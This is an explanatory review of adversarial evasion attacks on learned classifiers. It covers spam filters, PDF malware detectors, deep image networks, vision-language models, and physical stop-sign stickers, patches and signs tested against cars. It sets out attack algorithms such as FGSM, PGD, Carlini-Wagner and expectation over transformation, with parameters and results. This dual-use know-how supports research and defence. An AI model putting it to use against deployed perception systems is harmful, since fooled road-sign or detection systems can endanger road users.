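# Shared Vulnerabilities of Learned Classifiers in Vision, Sound, Radio and Other Sensing

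## What a learned classifier is and how it can be attacked

A learned classifier is a program that assigns inputs to categories using a rule that a training procedure, rather than a programmer, derived from labelled examples. Cars use such programs to recognise road signs, phones to recognise speech, radio receivers to distinguish types of signal, and heart monitors to detect abnormal rhythms. Someone who tries to fool a classifier usually succeeds, often with a change so slight that other people would still put the input in its original category. Researchers call an input built to do this an adversarial example.

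The study of such inputs and related attacks is called adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, counted more than 11,000 papers on the field posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. They sort attacks partly by when they happen. A poisoning attack corrupts the training examples or the model before the model is used. An evasion attack comes after training and changes only the input that the classifier receives. The subject here is evasion. It needs no access to training data, so anyone who can put up a sign, play a sound or send an email can try it.

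### From an input to a category

Suppose a spam filter has weights for four words: +2.0 for "free", +1.5 for "pills", −1.2 for "meeting" and −1.8 for "syllable". A message's score s is the sum of its words' weights plus a constant of −1.0, and the filter marks the message as spam if s is above zero. "Free pills" scores 2.0 + 1.5 − 1.0 = 2.5. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts that score into a probability of spam, about 92%. A classifier with more than two categories computes a score for each and chooses the category with the highest score.

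Real filters worked the same way but were larger. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek examined two popular types. Both could be reduced to a threshold and a list of weights for just under 290,000 features.

Some filters set their weights by counting how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Most modern classifiers learn their weights using a loss, a number that measures how wrong the current rule is on a labelled example. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. The filter gave "free pills", which is labelled as spam, a 92% probability of being spam, so the loss is −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. If the probability had been 10%, the loss would be 2.3. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes that show how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Training moves every weight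 a small step against its slope and repeats this over the labelled examples until the loss stops falling.

An attacker can use the same calculus, but hold the weights fixed and take the slopes of the score with respect to the input. This gradient shows which input values to change and in which direction. For the toy filter, the slopes are the word weights. Adding "meeting" and "syllable" lowers the score from 2.5 to −0.5 and the probability of spam to 38%. The filter then lets the message through, although it still advertises pills.

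Nothing in the training required the filter to capture what people mean by spam. Any weights that separated the labelled messages would do. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, made this point about naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time, which scores particular words whatever they mean. Swapping words for synonyms was enough to raise the number of spam messages it missed from 94 to 408, out of 481. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, found the same gap in detectors of malicious PDF files. Their detectors counted structural keywords in a file. Keywords such as /Linearized and /Comment occur mainly in legitimate files, and an attacker can add them without touching the malicious code. So the keyword counts sorted the collected files well, but they were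 never a definition of malice. (Why classifiers of images and sound leave room for much subtler changes is a harder question, and one for experiment.)

### The formal definition

Write x for an input as a list of numbers, y for its correct category and f(x) for the category that the classifier predicts. Given an input that the classifier gets right, an adversarial example is x + δ, where the change δ satisfies

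‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. Take a grey image of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 values, each between 0 and 255. Shifting every pixel by 2 levels gives an L∞ size of 2, an L2 size of 56 and an L1 size of 1,568. Shifting one pixel by 200 levels gives 200 in all three norms. The first change is a hundred times smaller than the second by L∞, but almost eight times larger by L1. Two results with different norms therefore can't be compared by their budgets alone. Biggio and Roli (2017) also note in *Wild Patterns*,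 a history of the field, that L2 and L∞ budgets tend to produce a faint blur over the whole image, while L1 budgets tend to produce a scatter of strongly altered pixels.

The formula does not measure human perception, so the budget stands in, imperfectly, for the condition that a person still perceives the original category. In one test, Biggio and colleagues altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier labelled it a "7", with an L1 budget of 5,000 grey levels. One version of the attack produced an image that only weakly resembled a 7. Another, within the same budget, produced an image that looked much like a mixture of the two digits, and a human reader might reasonably hesitate over it too.

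Near x, the gradient gives a good estimate of the effect of any small change δ. If g is the quantity the attacker wants to increase, then g(x + δ) is roughly g(x) plus the sum of each slope times the corresponding change. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) derives from this that the best move under an L∞ budget is to change every value by the full ε, upward where the slope is positive and downward where it is negative. The estimate gets worse as the change grows, because most classifiers are not linear. The usual remedy is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a small step, recomputes the gradient, moves the input back inside the budget if it has left it, and repeats.

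The function g depends on the attacker's goal. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer, so they raise the highest wrong score relative to the correct one, and the input tends to move into the nearest wrong category. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, and raises that score above all the others. Targeted attacks are generally harder because the chosen category may be far from the original input.

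Biggio and Roli argue that an adversarial example need not be the smallest change that works, though people often assume it must be. Finding the smallest change is a good way to study how sensitive a classifier is. But someone attacking a real system would change the input as much as their constraints allow to get a confident error, because an input that only just crosses the boundary fails as soon as the operator slightly changes the threshold.

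### What the attacker has access to

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters and can at most submit inputs and see the model's scores or only its final category. Vassilev and colleagues also use "gray-box" for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters. Researchers test classifiers with white-box attacks, even though such access is often unrealistic, to see how they perform in the worst case.

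The spam experiments show how much access to the filter helps an attacker. Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to get half of the currently blocked spam past the filter. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, because so much spam already contained random words that they had become a sign of it. Words common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked far better. With the right source of words, fewer than 150 were enough, even without feedback from the filter. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30. Such an attacker started with one blocked and one accepted message and changed words until the two differed by a single word, with one still blocked and the other still accepted. Adding any other word to the blocked message then showed whether that word helped spam get through.

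An attacker without access to the target can also build a substitute, called a surrogate. An adversarial example transfers if it succeeds against a model other than the one it was built on. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 PDF files, labelled by querying the target, and used the surrogates' gradients to craft their attacks. These attacks got past the real detectors only slightly less often than attacks made with full knowledge. Transfer was fairly easy here because the surrogate used the same features and the same kind of learning algorithm as the target. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows what task the system performs, and so has a fair idea of the data used to build it.

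### Two kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because a better, untried attack could only lower it.

Dalvi and colleagues provide an early example of how much accuracy with and without an attack can differ. Their test collection held 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Without an attack, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages and wrongly blocked 2 legitimate ones, a clean accuracy of about 97%. When an attacker with full knowledge of the filter could add up to 20 words to each spam message, the filter missed all 481. Overall accuracy was still 83%, but every message the filter classified correctly was legitimate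 mail that the attacker had not altered.

Results at a single attack budget can also mislead, because the classifier that is more accurate on clean inputs may collapse sooner as the budget grows. Biggio and Roli therefore recommend plotting accuracy against a growing budget. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report clean and robust accuracy together and to compare systems at equal budgets.

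### From the physical world to a decision

In most perception systems, the classifier is one of several processing steps. When a car approaches a stop sign, for example, a camera turns the light reflected off the sign into numbers, and preprocessing software crops and rescales the image. The classifier then computes its scores and picks a category. Further software tracks the object from frame to frame, predicts where other road users will go, plans a path and operates the brakes. To affect how the car drives, an attacker who works in the physical world needs a change that still fools the classifier after image capture and preprocessing, and the later software must not correct or discard the resulting error.

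An attack can target either the sensor or the classifier in this chain. A sensor attack makes the device record false data, regardless of which program reads it. For example, an attacker might fire laser pulses into a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance by timing reflected light, so that it registers points where there is only air. A classifier attack exploits the learned rule while the sensor records accurate data, as when a camera correctly records a sticker on a stop sign but the classifier mislabels the sign. One way to tell the two apart is to consider what a careful person would see in the recorded data. That person would still see a stop sign with a sticker on it, but might well see an obstacle in the false LiDAR points. Some attacks do both, using false sensor readings designed to exploit a particular classifier's weaknesses.

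Neither kind automatically causes harm. In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and traced what must happen for a false reading to have a physical consequence. One of their cases is a LiDAR attack that fabricates a vehicle ahead to make a car brake hard. Placing the phantom directly in front of the car often fails because faking an object closer than 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors and good detectors. They consider it more feasible to create a phantom at medium range that appears to move. If it persists over enough frames, the tracking software tracks it as a real object, the prediction software extends its motion into the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. Both methods also require the false LiDAR reading to outweigh the camera's when the car combines the two.

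Later stages can thus filter an error out or make it worse. Tracking, for instance, can carry an error through the frames in which an attack fails. The analysis by Zhang and colleagues is qualitative, drawn up by experts with proof-of-concept tests for several of the newly identified routes, so it is a better guide to which conditions matter than to how often they hold. It does show why a high attack success rate against a classifier can't be read as a crash rate. Tekeste and colleagues make the same distinction when they treat robustness as a property of a model and safety as a property of the system around it.

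### Before deep networks

The first experiments were on spam filters, because spammers were already attacking them. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) describes two attacks he had presented at MIT in 2004. Despite the paper's title, they were mostly what is now called evasion. In the first, he added random words to a spam message, and 0.04% of the messages were delivered. In the second, he also included a remote image that reported back if the message arrived, and he trained a second filter on the results. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get the spam through. Blocking remote images was enough to stop the second attack.

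Later that year, Dalvi and colleagues were the first to formalize the problem. They modeled it as a game in which the attacker looks for the easiest way to change a message so that it scores below the threshold, and they assumed that the attacker knew the filter completely. The following year, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* dropped that assumption and showed how an attacker could reverse-engineer a linear classifier.

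All these targets were linear, and for a while many researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. Biggio and Roli recount a 2013 case in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Only 0.025% of the malicious files got through, and the two suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert. But their attack was suited to linear classifiers. An attacker doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient shows which features to change.

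Biggio and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, applied that idea. Adding five to ten keywords defeated a linear detector almost every time. A nonlinear support vector machine, which classifies a file by its similarity to selected training examples, was somewhat harder to defeat. Small neural networks at first seemed much more robust, but only because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient gave the attack no direction to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack defeated the networks too. This work preceded the first attacks on deep image networks, which revealed the same weakness from a different starting point and made it widely known.

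## Photographs changed too slightly for people to notice

By 2013 deep neural networks classified photographs far better than any earlier method. A deep network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The last layer gives a score for every category. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that even these accurate networks can give different answers for two images that people can't tell apart.

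For each image x they picked a wrong label and looked for the smallest change δ, by the L2 norm, that made the network output that label while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so they minimised a sum instead:

c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, chosen label).

The loss is low when the network gives the chosen label, and the constant c sets how strong the penalty is for a large change. The researchers tried different values of c to find the smallest change that still made the network give that label.

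One target was AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. It labelled every altered photograph in a random sample "ostrich". Across 64 images, the average change was 0.0065 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. On every network, the search succeeded for every image tested.

The direction of the change mattered much more than its size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes of about 0.06 designed to fool the classifier reduced its accuracy to zero.

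More surprisingly, networks trained separately shared the weakness. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves, trained two networks of different sizes on the first half and trained a third on the second half. They then altered test images just enough to fool the first network every time. Those images fooled the second network 26.2% of the time and the third only 5.9%. Random noise of the same size caused error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, so the changes did transfer to the network with different training data, but weakly. When they enlarged the same changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 98% for the second network and 43% for the third, while noise of that size still caused errors less than 3% of the time. An attacker without access to the target network therefore has good reason to make larger changes than are needed to fool their own network, as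 Biggio and Roli later advised.

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each AlexNet layer could amplify a small change. The limits for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is almost 800,000. Because the network's actual amplification may be lower, this high limit doesn't show that adversarial examples exist, although a low one would rule them out.

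"Intriguing properties of neural networks" only suggests a cause, which is that adversarial examples may sit in tiny pockets, too rare to turn up in a test set but so densely scattered that one lies near every image. Rational numbers are similar, in that there is one arbitrarily close to any real number, but a real number picked at random is almost never rational. The suggestion leaves unclear why two networks trained on different data should have the same pockets.

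### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks are easy to fool because they are too close to linear.

Take a purely linear score, computed like the spam filter's. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and that the attacker may change each value by 1/255, a single brightness step. If each change has the same sign as its weight, they all push the score up, and the total is

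150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values. That square root is 388 here, so the score moves by about 0.015. The two changes are the same size by the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, but the first has 388 times the effect. A shift of 5.9 can take a probability from 5% to 95%, whereas a shift of 0.015 moves that 5% by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

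If an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε, and the weights have an average magnitude of m, the attacker can move the score by up to εmn. This effect grows with the number of inputs even though the limit on each change stays fixed.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that their designers keep them close to it, because nearly linear functions are easier to train. So they used the usual linear estimate for the loss J:

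J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where gᵢ is the slope for the i-th value. Under an L∞ budget the best δᵢ is ε times the sign of gᵢ, which gives

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient with respect to the input. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It computes the gradient once, whereas the 2013 search had to solve an optimisation problem for each image.

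Their best-known demonstration used a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google. The budget was ε = 0.007, which matches the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales the pixels. According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a review of the field, GoogLeNet gave the original a 57.7% probability of being a panda and the altered copy a 99.3% probability of being a gibbon.

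The method also worked on whole test sets, though with larger changes to the pixels. At ε = 0.25, a maxout network, a type of deep network, misclassified 89.4% of the MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, a similar network misclassified 87.15% at ε = 0.1. A shift of 0.25 is visible, but Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits.

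### The linear explanation and its critics

Goodfellow and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for their explanation. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under FGSM, so a model doesn't have to be deep to be fooled. When they moved a digit further along the FGSM direction, a deep network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels held over a wide range, which wouldn't happen if the errors occurred only in isolated pockets.

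Linearity might also explain transfer. If deep networks all resemble a linear classifier fitted to the same data, they should make the same mistakes. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For a maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near stored points, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the transferred errors, but not all.

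Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, agreed that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity is sufficient to produce them. Applied to the calculation above, their first objection is that a shift of 5.9 matters only if it is about the size of ordinary scores, which are also sums over all the inputs. If the values of a typical photograph line up with the weights by just 0.1 on average, it scores about 150, and 5.9 is negligible. Both numbers grow in proportion to the number of pixels.

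To test whether having more inputs makes images easier to attack, researchers enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of values by more than fifty. Making a linear classifier fail on 99% of the digits took a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes. If the number of inputs were what mattered, the larger images should have needed a much smaller change.

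Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem with no adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and its right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learned to ignore the noise. To change its answer, an attacker had to turn the right half from black towards white, far enough that a person would also classify the image differently. Tanay and Griffin admit that the problem is artificial, but one such case is enough to refute the claim that linearity always leads to adversarial examples.

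Their own explanation starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate two classes correctly where it cuts through the sheet, yet tilt so far that it lies close to the sheet on either side. A small step off the sheet then crosses the boundary if it is in a direction in which real images hardly vary, and random noise rarely points in that direction.

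The effect can be large with almost no loss of accuracy. In one of their calculations, the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and a millionth of that in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° along the second direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but by their formula it brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point. Accuracy on a test set therefore can't be used to distinguish a safe boundary from a badly tilted one.

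The mathematics applies only to linear classifiers. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting its training data too closely, kept the tilt small. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that generic regularisation did not significantly reduce the vulnerability of deep networks. Tilting may still occur in deep networks, but these experiments don't establish that it causes their failures or that regularisation would prevent them.

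Later measurements went against the strict form of the linear explanation. Many deep networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and change slope only at the boundaries. If the strict form were correct, an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

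A looser version of the claim still holds, because a line with many small bends can be nearly straight overall. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) followed the straight path from each of 1,000 test images in two collections to its adversarial version. The target category's score rose almost in proportion to distance along the path, with a correlation above 0.9.

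There is less support for the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 test images for perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. In an ordinary network, the change needed to cross the boundary was still hard to see in the fiftieth direction, and the boundary usually stayed close in the directions between them. This fits the broad regions that Goodfellow and colleagues described. But Paiton and colleagues also found flatter boundaries in networks that had been made harder to fool by training on adversarial examples. If excess linearity were the whole problem, those boundaries should have been more curved. Later experiments on the cause have therefore looked at the training data as well as the shape of the network.

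### Many small steps

FGSM takes one step based on a linear estimate, which becomes less accurate as the step grows. Kurakin and colleagues, whose method Carlini and Wagner describe, took many smaller steps and clipped the total change to the allowed limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) combined such steps with random starting points and made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard test.

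To attack an image x with correct label y under an L∞ budget ε, PGD works like this:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and +ε to each pixel value. The result is the starting image x₀.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image xₜ.
3. Move every value by a small step α, upward where the slope is positive and downward where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the budget. A value more than ε from the original returns to the nearest permitted value, and the same goes for values below 0 or above 1.
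5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from another random point, as often as time allows, and keep the most damaging result.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to the formula

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))),

where Π stands for the projection. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10 they trained with 7 steps of 2 brightness levels and a budget of 8.

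Mądry and colleagues also supplied evidence that PGD can be trusted. The loss around an image has many separate peaks, so a search that only climbs might easily stop at a low one. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several test images, and the runs ended at different peaks of nearly equal height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher ones. The conjecture is an extrapolation from two small image collections, and the evidence doesn't rule out a rare, much higher peak.

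The extra steps may hardly be necessary against an undefended network. In the same study, FGSM alone cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. The extra steps matter more against networks trained to resist FGSM at large budgets, which had no resistance to PGD.

### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the greatest damage. Carlini and Wagner had taken the problem from the other side a year earlier: they fixed the wrong label and looked for the smallest change that produces it, as Szegedy and colleagues had done, but with a much better search. For the L2 norm, they solved

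minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where

f(x′) = max( highest score of any other category − score of the target, −κ ).

While another category is ahead of the target, f is positive and drives the search to keep changing the image. With κ at zero, f stops doing this as soon as the target draws level. A larger κ makes the search continue until the target leads by that amount, which requires a bigger change but produces a more confident error.

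Much of the improvement came from the choice of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions, and the best gave changes about a third as large as those from the worst. The usual classification loss did less well because it is almost flat around a confidently classified image. Its slope averaged about one millionth there, compared with one half near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, when the search moves quickly and does little to keep the change small.

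To keep pixel values valid, they wrote each one as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and let the optimiser vary w freely. They searched for the smallest c that still gave a success by repeatedly halving the search range. Finally, they rounded the pixels to whole brightness levels, because saving the image would erase changes that fell between two levels.

Carlini and Wagner also made versions of their attack for other norms. They compared these with earlier attacks on Inception v3, a later Google network, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the success rate and the average L∞ change on the 0-to-1 scale.

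| Attack | Any wrong label | Randomly chosen label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100%, 0.004 | 2%, 0.064 | 0% |
| Repeated sign steps | 100%, 0.004 | 99%, 0.01 | 98%, 0.03 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100%, 0.004 | 100%, 0.006 | 100%, 0.01 |

All the methods succeeded at untargeted attacks with changes of about one brightness step. The better search helped when the attacker wanted a particular answer. It also helped when changes were measured in the L2 norm, where the average untargeted change was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier attack. Another version altered as few pixels as possible and needed to change an average of 48, out of more than 89,000, to cause an error of any kind.

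The stronger attack also made changes that were harder for people to interpret. In an earlier experiment, researchers had started from a blank image and changed pixels until a network classified it as a chosen digit, and for some digits the shape became recognisable. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with the stronger attack, no digit was recognisable.

### Undefended image models today

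Models newer than AlexNet, GoogLeNet and Inception v3 still fail if they have no defence. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grey images of clothing, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD and three restarts at ε = 0.1. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images fell from 91.6% to exactly zero. The network misclassified most of the images that he tracked step by step at the first step.

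Models that answer questions about photographs are also vulnerable, though to different degrees. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted PGD against two of them. LLaVA-1.5, which reads images through a public encoder called CLIP, lost up to 36 percentage points of accuracy. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision lost about 10, although it was less accurate on unaltered images to begin with. Both models, released in 2023 and 2024, are open, so the attackers had their parameters. The results don't show how well the same images would work against a closed commercial model.

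Training on adversarial examples clearly reduces this vulnerability but does not remove it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that ConvNeXt-L, a large network trained this way, classifies 78.8% of unmodified ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy falls by almost 19 points, to 60.1%, under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, even when the changes are limited to four brightness steps, which few people would notice.

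## Road signs, printed patches and patterned cars

The attacks on photographs described so far edit the image file directly, sometimes by a single brightness step per pixel. Someone who alters a road sign can't control each pixel the camera records. The sign covers few pixels from far away and many close up, looks narrower from the side, and changes brightness in sun and shade. Printers also can't reproduce every colour, and very faint patterns disappear in the ink. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier findings that even minor transformations can cancel the effect of an adversarial image.

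In exchange, the attacker can make much larger changes, because drivers are used to dirt, graffiti and faded paint. They still recognize a stop sign with a few strips of tape on it.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built the distortions into the search itself. Their method is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations t that the object might undergo before it reaches the classifier, such as rotation, rescaling, dimmer light or printing errors. The search then looks for the altered object x′ that does best on average:

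minimise Eₜ[ loss(t(x′), target) ], subject to Eₜ[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] < ε.

Here x is the original object, "target" is the label the attacker wants, d is a distance, and Eₜ is the average over transformations drawn from T. The limit on the change also applies after the transformation, because people see only the transformed object.

Nobody can compute the average over every possible view, so the attacker draws a batch of B random transformations, averages their gradients and takes a step, using PGD or a similar search. For road signs, Sitawarin and colleagues had turned this into a recipe in 2018, which Morgulis and colleagues adopted. It minimises

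(c/B) · Σ f(tᵢ(x + M·δ)) + max(‖δ‖, ε_min),

where the mask M confines the change δ to the sign and f is Carlini and Wagner's function from the previous section. Changes smaller than ε_min cost nothing, because they would probably vanish when the attacker enlarges the small image to the size of a real sign. Once the target label leads by the margin κ in one view, that view no longer affects the search, which then works on the views where the attack still fails.

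Morgulis and colleagues drew new transformations at every step, whereas Sitawarin's group had fixed its set at the start. With 3,000 steps and a batch of 32, the search covers 96,000 random views. Morgulis's group also changed the brightness adjustment, scaling the image's brightness instead of adding a constant to every pixel, which is closer to how light changes outdoors.

### The dispute over moving cameras

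In July 2017 Lu, Sibai and colleagues published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. They printed stop signs altered by the standard attacks of the time and photographed them from different distances and angles. Neural networks still identified the signs correctly in most of the photographs. Lu and colleagues argued that an attack that works only from certain positions would do little harm, because an approaching car's camera captures a sign many times, from changing distances and angles.

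Their experiment was sound, but the attacks they tested had not been optimised for a moving camera. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle. Google's Inception v3 network labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints and labelled it correctly in only 2. A printed baseball designed to be classified as espresso was less effective. The network labelled it "espresso" in 59 photographs and correctly in 10.

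The other reply, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), describes an attack on a classifier of American road signs that was 91% accurate on its test images. The aim was to make it read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The team used simulated views and also photographed real signs from different positions. A first search with an L1 penalty, which favours a few strong changes, showed which parts of the sign mattered most. A second search, with an extra penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, covered those parts with black and white rectangles that looked like ordinary vandalism.

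In still photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away at several angles, the classifier classified the stickered sign as a 45 mph limit every time. The researchers then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and ran the classifier on every tenth frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. These were white-box attacks, and the classifier received images already cropped to the sign.

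In a second paper that autumn, Lu and colleagues argued that cropping and resizing every image to the same dimensions had removed most of the variation in distance and angle that was supposed to protect a car. They showed the stickered signs to two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which receive the whole scene and have to locate objects in it as well as name them. Both still found the stop signs.

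That was a fair objection to the experiment, but by December Lu, Sibai and Fabry had themselves built physical stop signs that fooled detectors. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues made stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO with a success rate of 63.5%, though the rate was only 18.9% on a different detector. These results refuted the claim that moving cameras make such attacks harmless, at least when the attacker has the model.

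### Patches

Stickers suggest a different kind of budget. Instead of limiting how far each pixel may change, the attacker can choose a small area and change it without limit. If M is 1 inside that area and 0 elsewhere, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·p,

where p is the pattern, called an adversarial patch. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, used EOT to optimise p over many photographs as well as many positions and sizes. The finished patch doesn't depend on a particular scene. Their best-known one made a classifier label a banana as a toaster when the printed patch lay beside it on the table.

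In a hiding attack, stickers on a real road sign stop a vision system from detecting it. In an appearing attack, a printed poster makes the system report a sign that isn't there.

A patch can also work from outside the object. In *Adversarial Background*, Onoda, Tsuruoka and colleagues covered the scene around people with a pattern and measured recall, the share of people that a detector finds. In simulation, recall fell by 43 percentage points for one version of YOLO, and by 35 points when ObjectSeeker, a leading defence against patches, protected the detector. When they displayed the scenes on a 70-inch monitor and filmed them, the pattern prevented detection in 70% of frames. A monitor supplies its own light and stands still, so this test differs considerably from an outdoor one.

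Patches meet the condition that people still perceive the original category, but they are conspicuous. In *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treat this as the main obstacle to wearing them. Their garment looks like a plain black T-shirt until small heating units make a pattern appear in heat-sensitive dye.

### A production car on a test track

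In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues tested a commercial sign-recognition system in a car on a test track in the Negev desert, which neither side in the 2017 dispute had done. They could see only the final output of the car's model, not the model itself, so they designed their signs to fool their own networks, trained on 11,400 photographs of German speed-limit signs, and relied on the attack transferring to the car. They expected fewer than 5% of the signs to work.

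The signs also had to look acceptable to people, and the usual norms for measuring changes to an image were little help. A small red dot on a white sign catches the eye, yet its L2 size can be smaller than that of a pale grey dot because red changes fewer of the three colour channels. The researchers therefore used only shades of grey, which a driver might mistake for wear or sun damage.

Printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive, so the researchers first tested candidates on a television. They displayed about 1,500 signs and photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away, at angles of up to 45 degrees. Another network with a different design then classified the photographs. About 100 signs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the unaltered sign correctly. The researchers picked the final set from these by hand and placed the printed signs around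 the track, mixed with normal ones.

Over several laps at 30 to 70 km/h, about 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. These signs had already survived two rounds of selection, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often an unselected adversarial sign would work. It includes cases where the system displayed the speed the attacker had chosen and cases where it froze for about a minute, which nobody had expected but the researchers counted as a success. They counted it as a failure when the system displayed nothing, because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a reasonable response.

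### Thirty tests on four recent cars

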